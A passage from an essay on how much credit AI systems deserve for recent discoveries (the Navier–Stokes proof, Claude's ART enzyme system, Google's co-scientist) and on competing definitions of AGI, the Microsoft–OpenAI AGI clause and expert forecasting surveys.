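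People did contribute to the August results in other ways. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that people and the model together turned the arguments into manuscripts, and that the model then translated them into Lean. SiliconANGLE points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. A small mistake in translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean would still accept the proof.

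### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much bigger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem found by an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable than Astra. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. The model found that the equations can break down, in what Smithsonian Magazine describes as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti.

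The search took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of agent time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also reports that they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents could still have been autonomous if the mathematicians only set the goal, but "direction" could also include suggesting a method.

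Scientific American reports that two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the method, called forcing. Yet Córdoba was "a little bit in shock" at the announcement, so knowing the method hadn't made the answer obvious even to him, and the agents apparently still had a great deal to work out. TVP World adds that the breakdown happens when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, but the result doesn't settle what happens without one.

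There is also a dispute about what OpenAI's staff knew. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that the two had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Many mathematicians consider such a result a step towards Navier–Stokes. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress within the previous week and adopted the method they were using on the full problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says OpenAI's effort began on 1 September. That timing fits his allegation but could be a coincidence, and the finished proof can't show whether he is right.

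How much credit the agents deserve depends on what help they had. If someone at OpenAI named the method in the prompt, the agents began with a main idea, like a model that is told to multiply all the primes together and add one. If OpenAI's staff had only heard that a solution was within reach, they gave the agents a well-chosen problem and perhaps some urgency, which Einstein got from competing with Hilbert. If the agents found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach by reading, they did what mathematicians normally do. The first prompt, with its date and attachments, would help a lot in establishing which of these happened.

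OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, which it had checked itself. The Rundown AI reported on 9 September that neither independent acceptance nor recognition by the Clay Institute had been established. Mathematicians could not have examined a proof like this in a day, so that report isn't evidence against it. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. If even a fraction of the results hold up, luck can hardly explain them. But to work out a success rate, we would need to know how many problems the model tried, and someone would have to find out how many of the results were already known.

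### A new enzyme system

Axios connects the Navier–Stokes dispute to a wider worry that researchers may not be able to use AI companies' tools safely for unpublished work. The same worry arose two weeks later in biology, where the public record of how people and AI divided the work is more detailed.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It includes a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

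Descriptions of Claude's part in discovering a novel enzyme system vary. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with discovering it "autonomously" and also "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the discovery "Claude-led". Reuters' headline was *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

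*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

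The agents found ART while pursuing a tangent. One of them was looking through the DNA next to an odd reverse transcriptase when it noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye". It counted the repeats, checked whether any known system or published paper matched them, and wrote its report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software, which sorts sequences by features people have specified beforehand, misses oddities that fall outside those features. If their account is accurate, nobody had told the agent to look for repeats.

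Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already made the discovery and had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reprinted the New York Times report of his claim. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of that report, gives his dates and Anthropic's reply. Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", in a report carried by Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

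| Human input | Anthropic's account | Mestre and outside scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Claude did not train on users' conversations, and the biology team has no access to them | Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts, and worries that they reached its training |
| Earlier knowledge | Earlier research had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic knew of no publication describing the whole system | Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group found the associated RNAs over a year before the announcement |
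| Goal | Staff chose this type of enzyme as a test case and wrote one brief | Mestre suspects more human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests |
| Guidance during the search | None for 21.5 hours | Gustavo Sudre of King's College London accepts that Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting |
| Design and tools | The team built a harness in which agents could plan, review and open tasks | Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists |
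| Selection | Agents cut thousands of candidates to 19 reports, which people reviewed | Finkelstein says that AI is good at such searches "when orchestrated by experts" |
| Checking | Anthropic's scientists ran laboratory tests, but nobody had peer-reviewed the paper | Mestre says his group had already analysed data from the same 2022 experiment |

One of Mestre's two explanations for the overlap is that his work somehow reached the model through training. He doesn't claim that Anthropic took it deliberately, and he acknowledges that he can't show it reached the model. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also reports no established evidence that it did. Yoon and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Their session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, which they trace to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.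 These signals make it plausible that Claude noticed the pattern in the data, but they don't completely rule out a leak, because a model that had seen Mestre's drafts might have been more inclined to look beside the right enzyme.

His other explanation, which he finds more plausible, is that people supplied more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. Anthropic's own account shows some of this, since it describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. If that training concentrated on how to find unusual reverse transcriptases, the scientists had shaped the search long before they wrote the brief. The published description doesn't show that it did, and biology students who get this kind of training still get credit for what they find later.

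The agents seem to have done most of the selecting. They narrowed about 200,000 enzyme clusters to 19, which takes as much information as about 13 yes-or-no answers, while humans picked one report out of those 19, which takes four or five. The comparison is rough because some choices need much more insight than others. It is less clear who did the follow-up. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* says Anthropic's scientists went back to data from a 2022 experiment and found that the repeats produced many small RNAs, but The Insider reports that Anthropic credits the AI with finding those data.

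Even if Mestre was first, Claude may have found the system independently. Scientists often make the same discovery separately, especially when they study the same public data. The system would then be new to Claude, in Boden's sense, but not to history. Mestre's priority would weaken the claim of independence only if his work reached the model or the people directing it.

The value of the finding is also uncertain. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that laboratory tests confirmed the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. But Anthropic doesn't know what the system does, and its scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. In Sudre's experience, most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Claude seems to have noticed the pattern and done the first round of analysis. Yoon and colleagues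 make a similar claim in their abstract, concluding that LLMs can "initiate" biological discoveries.

### When the laboratory already knew the answer

In February 2025, Google publicised a test of AI co-scientist, its system in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his laboratory at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying stretches of DNA that are found in bacteria and spread by using parts from phages. They had worked out why the same stretches appear in so many bacterial species but had not yet published the answer. Penadés put the question to the system without giving it their answer.

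Within two days the system ranked the laboratory's answer first: the DNA makes its own protein shells but takes tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so different tails let the same DNA enter different species. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

Much of the answer was in print before this result, which people have called an independent rediscovery. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* was published by the laboratory in 2023. New Scientist reported that the system had received this paper, and Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, though in separate pieces. The system therefore already had the idea of stolen tails, but still had to infer that tails from phages of different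 species would explain the islands' wide spread.

That is a real inference and a good example of combining familiar ideas, but it is much less than ten years' work in two days, as the result is popularly summarized. Researchers spent much of that decade on experiments, and without them nobody would have known that the top hypothesis was right. Penadés also knew the answer when he wrote the question, so he may have unintentionally included just the facts that mattered. Historical puzzles written with hindsight carry the same risk.

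Unlike the enzyme search, Co-scientist put the right hypothesis first by itself. But one question isn't enough to tell how often its first choice is right.

### Research with no answer to check

Much research has no clear test of success, such as whether a proof passes in Lean or whether DNA produces RNA in a laboratory, and someone has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of research. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

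The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help. But they did not make substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both pieces of work. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one paper gave similar results.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Having the original authors as judges also avoids conference reviews, which can be hurried and inconsistent. But those authors might undervalue a good answer that differed from their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since July. A useful comparison would be to give human researchers outside the original teams the same questions and the same six days, and have the authors grade their work without knowing who did it.

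In this experiment the agents needed almost no guidance and still fell short on the research, so independence during a task isn't enough. The result fits the view of Shalyt and colleagues that judging which ideas are worth pursuing is harder for AI than producing them. People had already done much of that judging in the mathematical cases. Bloom chose 68 interesting problems out of 652, and the Clay Institute had marked Navier–Stokes as important a quarter of a century earlier.

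### What records would settle these disputes?

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's recent successes in research mathematics an "existence proof". One success is enough to show that a machine can make a significant contribution, but not how often that happens or how much of the contribution came from the prompt.

Outsiders need a prompt's exact wording to judge how much it contributed to a discovery. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's $100,000 effort to have Claude look for cryptographic weaknesses. It included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", which may have made the model try harder but contains no cryptography. A company could truthfully use the phrase "high-level direction" for both that instruction and a prompt that named the weak step in a cipher.

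A convincing record of an AI's independence would begin before the work did. The company would register the problems it planned to try and the budget for each, so that failures were counted. It would keep the first prompt, everything attached to it, and every later message from a person, including those in runs it abandoned and restarted. If researchers try a prompt five times and improve it after each failure, the final run may finish without further human input, but its prompt will contain what they learned from the first four.

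The record would also need to show what the agents looked up, who chose among their results, and on what grounds. Epoch AI already does part of this for FrontierMath Erdős. For solutions from its own attempts, it gives the model and the date, and links to the proof and to a transcript of the model's reasoning and the code it ran, where these have been published. A similar transcript would show whether the Navier–Stokes agents came up with the idea of forcing on their own or were given it at the start. It wouldn't show what OpenAI's mathematicians had heard before they wrote the prompt, so settling Buckmaster's allegation would also require their messages from that week.

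The enzyme dispute needs a different kind of evidence, because Mestre is worried about training. Anthropic couldn't publish its training data without exposing other people's work, but it could let an outside auditor search the data for passages from his drafts. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the search could miss paraphrases.

Researchers could also repeat the search with a capable model whose training data they know excludes users' conversations. If that model found ART in most runs from the same brief, Claude wouldn't have needed Mestre's drafts to find it. If it never found ART, Claude might have benefited from a leak, or the other model might be weaker, so the researchers would need to check that it could find other systems of similar difficulty. Running the brief many times would show whether Claude finds ART reliably or came across it by luck on one side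 path in 949 sessions.

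## Do today's systems meet the definition?

Scientists were arguing over the credit for particular discoveries when, in September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both suggested that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train its newest model.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would later say AGI was created around that time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

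A reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement. According to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman was therefore stating a personal belief and guessing how people would remember 2026, not reporting a result that Astra had achieved.

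Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he also said that Astra's training had used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 processors would come into operation. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition or further evidence.

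AGI Society found that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* shows that both had described a standard earlier in the year. Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed if it meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, a standard by which AGI predated Astra. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

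Brockman's earlier standard is more demanding, and OpenAI's own results suggest that Astra doesn't meet it yet. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Test designers may choose tasks so hard that people wouldn't score 100% either, but defending Astra on those grounds requires human scores, which Brockman didn't provide.

AGI Society also compares Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. For the original Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, its table lists "Prior GPT evidence", so the case for Astra on this test rests on older models. For autonomy, the listed results mostly show how often an agent completes an assigned task, which leaves open whether it could choose a worthwhile task or notice its own mistakes. AGI Society warns that Astra only helped to formalise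 and verify the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof can't count as Astra's own achievement.

### Which part of AGI is missing?

Researchers who have looked at the claims disagree partly because they care about different parts of the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Like Morris and colleagues, he separates how general a machine is from how well it performs, and he considers the first language models general even though they were barely articulate. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to everything else. People can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but he thinks language and reasoning are harder to separate in an LLM.

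Morris and colleagues had already objected that breadth isn't enough when the answers are unreliable. But if AGI requires only breadth, it existed before Astra's release, which only improved on it.

Joscha Bach wants a machine that learns much better than people do from much less reading, and he objects to how much computing current models use for even simple queries. Better answers from Astra wouldn't satisfy him if they came from more text and more chips. But his standard is well above human level, and it seems better suited to the superhuman machines that early AGI researchers expected to follow AGI.

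Ben Goertzel's objection is the closest to a definition that requires creation. He has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the published results show a major advance in agency and rapid learning but not yet open-ended invention.

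Goertzel's experience is worth taking seriously, but it is one person's impression, and how he used Astra may have shaped it. A researcher who gives a machine tasks from his own work will mostly see it do things he could have done. Goertzel is also an unusually high standard. Most people couldn't do everything he can, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Unlike Huang, he had a test, a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the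 "general" in AGI.

Some of the tasks are everyday ones, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others involve careful professional work, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. In three of them, the machine must produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays or Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. These three are an unusually direct test of whether a machine can create independently. A machine needs to complete only eight of the ten tasks to pass, so if it manages the other seven, it needs just one of these three.

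Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI. His estimate is not based on a trial, and he has a financial and reputational stake in the outcome. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that Marcus had also helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a definition of AGI based on a profile of mental abilities, but turned to the ten tasks when Huang made his claim. Forrester thinks several of the tasks look more like superintelligence and that independent critics keep changing the criteria. It accepts that AGI has arrived but calls it "just barely competent".

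The objection is fair for the three creative tasks, because hardly anyone wins a Nobel Prize, but it is much weaker for the film. Marcus and Brundage also published their list well before Astra existed, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test after seeing what the model could do.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney compared the claims with OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI's Charter requires a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and nobody at OpenAI has published evidence that Astra does.

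### The case that AGI was already here

A more careful argument for arrival appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, started from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They wanted breadth across fields that include mathematics, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and real strength within each field. They concluded that by reasonable standards such systems exist. "We are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence," they wrote, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

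They argue from the way we judge each other. We become confident of a new colleague's general intelligence by seeing what they can do, not by giving them a single decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, where three of the four work, describes the three tiers of evidence they used. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires results such as an olympiad gold medal, PhD-level problem-solving and competent creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make, and Chen and colleagues don't think AGI has to be superhuman.

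This seems a sensible way to avoid demanding an Einstein, but the evidence doesn't transfer smoothly from people to machines. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember tomorrow what a colleague explained today, so the medal is good evidence of many other abilities. A machine can have one of these abilities without the other, as GPT-5 showed by scoring full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, makes the related complaint that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, because human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities and the answer can be yes for some and no for others.

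In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) rejects the whole approach. He thinks the definition is circular, because a "cognitive" task is usually one that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a list of successful tasks can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He considers skill in mathematics or science only a consequence of that ability.

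Feser then argues that we already know computers can't do this. A stage magician never performs real magic, however good the trick, because the method is sleight of hand. Similarly, he thinks, a program responds to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so a better program only imitates more convincingly.

But nerve cells also respond to chemical and electrical signals and not to meanings, so the same argument seems to show that brains only imitate thought. Feser can avoid this conclusion because he doesn't believe that the human intellect is wholly physical. His argument about machines then depends on that view of the mind, and a reader who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept his conclusion.

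The answer also depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means reaching a conclusion by steps that support it, reasoning is more like long division, where a perfect imitation is the real thing, than like money, which has to come from the right issuer. We can then check the steps without settling what the machine understands. If reasoning means grasping concepts in Feser's sense, no test result could show that Astra reasons.

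### One claim, five verdicts

The people making these arguments don't address each other's claims because they measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, tries to show these differences with a procedure called DAF-AGI. Aguilera Briones groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, then rates a typical example of each on five questions, including whether it leads to a usable test and whether it takes a clear position on autonomy. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, and who may certify or revise it.

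To try this out, he wrote a typical claim of arrival: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He attributes this exact wording to nobody. The five families gave these verdicts:

| Family of definition | Is the claim certified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | It can be | Depends on accepting the chosen tasks as broad enough |
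| Economic value | Undecided | No evidence that the systems replace workers broadly |
| Levels of capability | No | DeepMind's grid placed the systems at Emerging |
| Profile of mental abilities | No | Serious gaps, above all in long-term memory |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

The phrase "a well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, but they require a machine to match that adult across the full range of abilities, while someone making the claim can pick the tasks on which machines do better. A system that beats the adult at essays, code and trivia but can't learn a new colleague's name would fail the Hendrycks test, even though it could be used to support the claim.

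The verdicts have limited value. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and he says that independent scorers still need to test the procedure. He also designed the new grouping when he regrouped the definitions to test whether the mismatch would remain. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. Astra has since done far better than 24% on the newer ARC-AGI-3, so the verdict on skill acquisition could change if someone repeated the scoring. The verdict on mental abilities is based on models no newer than GPT-5. The table therefore shows how a claim can pass or fail on the same evidence depending on the definition, but not that only one family of definition would certify Astra.

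Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence will end the disagreement. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts *essentially contested*. Two people can know how a country votes, who owns its newspapers and how its courts work, and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. "Democracy" describes a system and also praises it, so they are arguing about what deserves the praise. "Intelligent" works in a similar way. Someone who values invention and someone who values reliable work can watch Astra do the same things and disagree about whether it is intelligent.

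Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept fits AGI only in part. He thought that rival users of such a concept look back to a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Evidence can also narrow a dispute without ending it. Nobody thinks a thermostat is AGI, and if a machine could do everything that any person can do, few people would deny that it was AGI, except those who, like Feser, object on principle. The concept is most contested for machines that have some of the abilities we value and lack others, as current systems do.

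### When the verdict was worth money

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI depended on the contested concept of AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter gave the two companies no practical way to tell when the licence should end.

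Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test would be easier to apply than the Charter, but it has very little to do with intelligence. A narrow program might pass by placing advertisements exceptionally well, and a machine would fail if nobody would pay for its brilliant discoveries. The test doesn't require a system to reason or create, or limit how many employees could help it.

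In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which was a good reason to let neither decide alone. An independent panel could remove that conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to apply the contract's definition of AGI, and they might have reached a different verdict under another definition.

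OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have removed the AGI clause from their agreement before anyone had to apply it. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

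Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era about four months later. Under the previous terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. Because he spoke after the terms changed, he could make the claim without anyone checking it, though the timing doesn't show that the contract had kept him from making it earlier.

### Applying "independently of human input"

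If independence rules out all six kinds of human input, no current system meets the definition. No trained model or educated person could meet it, so we learn nothing about Astra in particular from its failure to do so.

If a machine only has to run unattended once someone has started it, today's systems are clearly independent, as Claude's enzyme search showed. So were the chatbots of 2023, since nobody intervened while they wrote a reply. This loose reading also makes creation easy to claim, because it allows a prompt to supply the main idea and a person to pick the best of a thousand attempts. Combined with Agüera y Arcas's view of generality, it implies that AGI arrived by 2023. But someone who thinks AGI requires reliable results across most tasks can accept that the systems are independent and still deny that they are AGI.

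Under the middle reading, people may supply the training data, design, tools and goal, but not guidance, selection or the main idea. Some results appear to meet this standard, including Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems. Claude's enzyme search came close, but people made the final selection.

Current systems can sometimes reason and create independently in this sense, but AGI must also be general, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The best examples come from different models, and mostly from mathematics, where a program can reject bad answers. When agents worked alone on open-ended research questions, the original authors rejected both results. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. Like many new shops, it lost money, $62,000 in its first four months, but the AI also showed poor ordinary judgement by falling behind on the rent and approving staff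 leave too readily.

Reliability is a further problem for a machine that works without supervision. Huxiu also reports that a model that can work alone for 12 hours with a 50% success rate can manage only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Unless a program can catch the failures, a person has to, and this reading tries to exclude that kind of human checking.

On the middle reading, nobody has shown that today's systems are AGI, but that doesn't mean they aren't. We credit people with creativity for small ideas, such as a good joke or a way to fix a gate. A machine gets little credit for such ideas because it may have read them somewhere, so the evidence that it creates comes mainly from problems that very few people could solve, such as proving an Erdős conjecture. Astra may be capable of ordinary invention in many fields where nobody has yet found a way to rule out recall.

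## How does the choice of definition change forecasts?

A small change in the wording of a question about AGI can move the expected date by decades. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can examine the same machines, but forecasters have only the question's wording to go by.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The survey, run by the research group AI Impacts, used two milestones instead of the term AGI. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as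 sitting on a jury. For both milestones, respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116.

Forecasts that machines will be able to do every task before they can do every job have the order wrong. A nurse's job, for example, consists of tasks such as taking blood, calming a frightened patient and deciding when to call a doctor. Machines that can do every task can do all of these, and so can do the job. They might even be able to do every job before they can do every task, since there are tasks that nobody does for a living.

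Differences in the researchers' backgrounds can't easily explain the gap, because the survey assigned the two questions at random. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the survey's first round, also found a gap, with full automation forecast in 122 years and high-level machine intelligence in about 45.

The latest round of the survey, whose results AI Impacts published in September 2026, narrows the gap to 56 years. The date for high-level machine intelligence has moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 1,580 researchers responded in December 2024, so their answers were almost two years old when published. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds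 its sample.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, discusses the possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who weren't given that instruction may have allowed for a catastrophe. But few people read survey instructions that closely. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing their staff, because the phrase "full automation of labour" suggests this.

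The essay's best guess is that people understood "task" as something narrow and well specified. A job also includes responsibilities that nobody could fully list. The survey may have encouraged this reading, because respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence had first considered a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Those who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about which job is hardest to automate will probably give a later date. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people both questions, or by swapping the examples.

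The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% at 17 years with the first method and 34 years with the second.

The 2116 forecast for full automation is unreliable. Respondents who were given fixed years considered at most the next 50, so any later date comes from a curve fitted to their answers. The curve also assumes that full automation is certain to happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe. The essay accepts "maybe never" as a reading of 2116.

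The only word in either definition that concerns independence is "unaided", and the survey doesn't explain it. It presumably rules out help during the work, but a respondent could also take it to rule out people checking the results. Creation is implied, because "every task" includes composing a symphony and proposing a theory of gravity. But no single machine has to be general. Since the definition refers to "machines", a thousand specialised programs could meet it together, although none of them would be AGI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a 2019 survey made this explicit, with a milestone that required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "collectively", and better than the median person paid to do them.

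### Conditions that someone can check

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. Its two main questions about AGI both require a single unified system, which excludes a collection of a thousand specialised programs.

The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, describes its conditions as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists four of them:

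1. The system passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversational programs.
2. It scores at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose questions take some knowledge of the world. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the system has to know that "it" is the trophy.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages. The full criteria also allow fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
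4. It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls.

The other question concerns the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, uses the same criteria:

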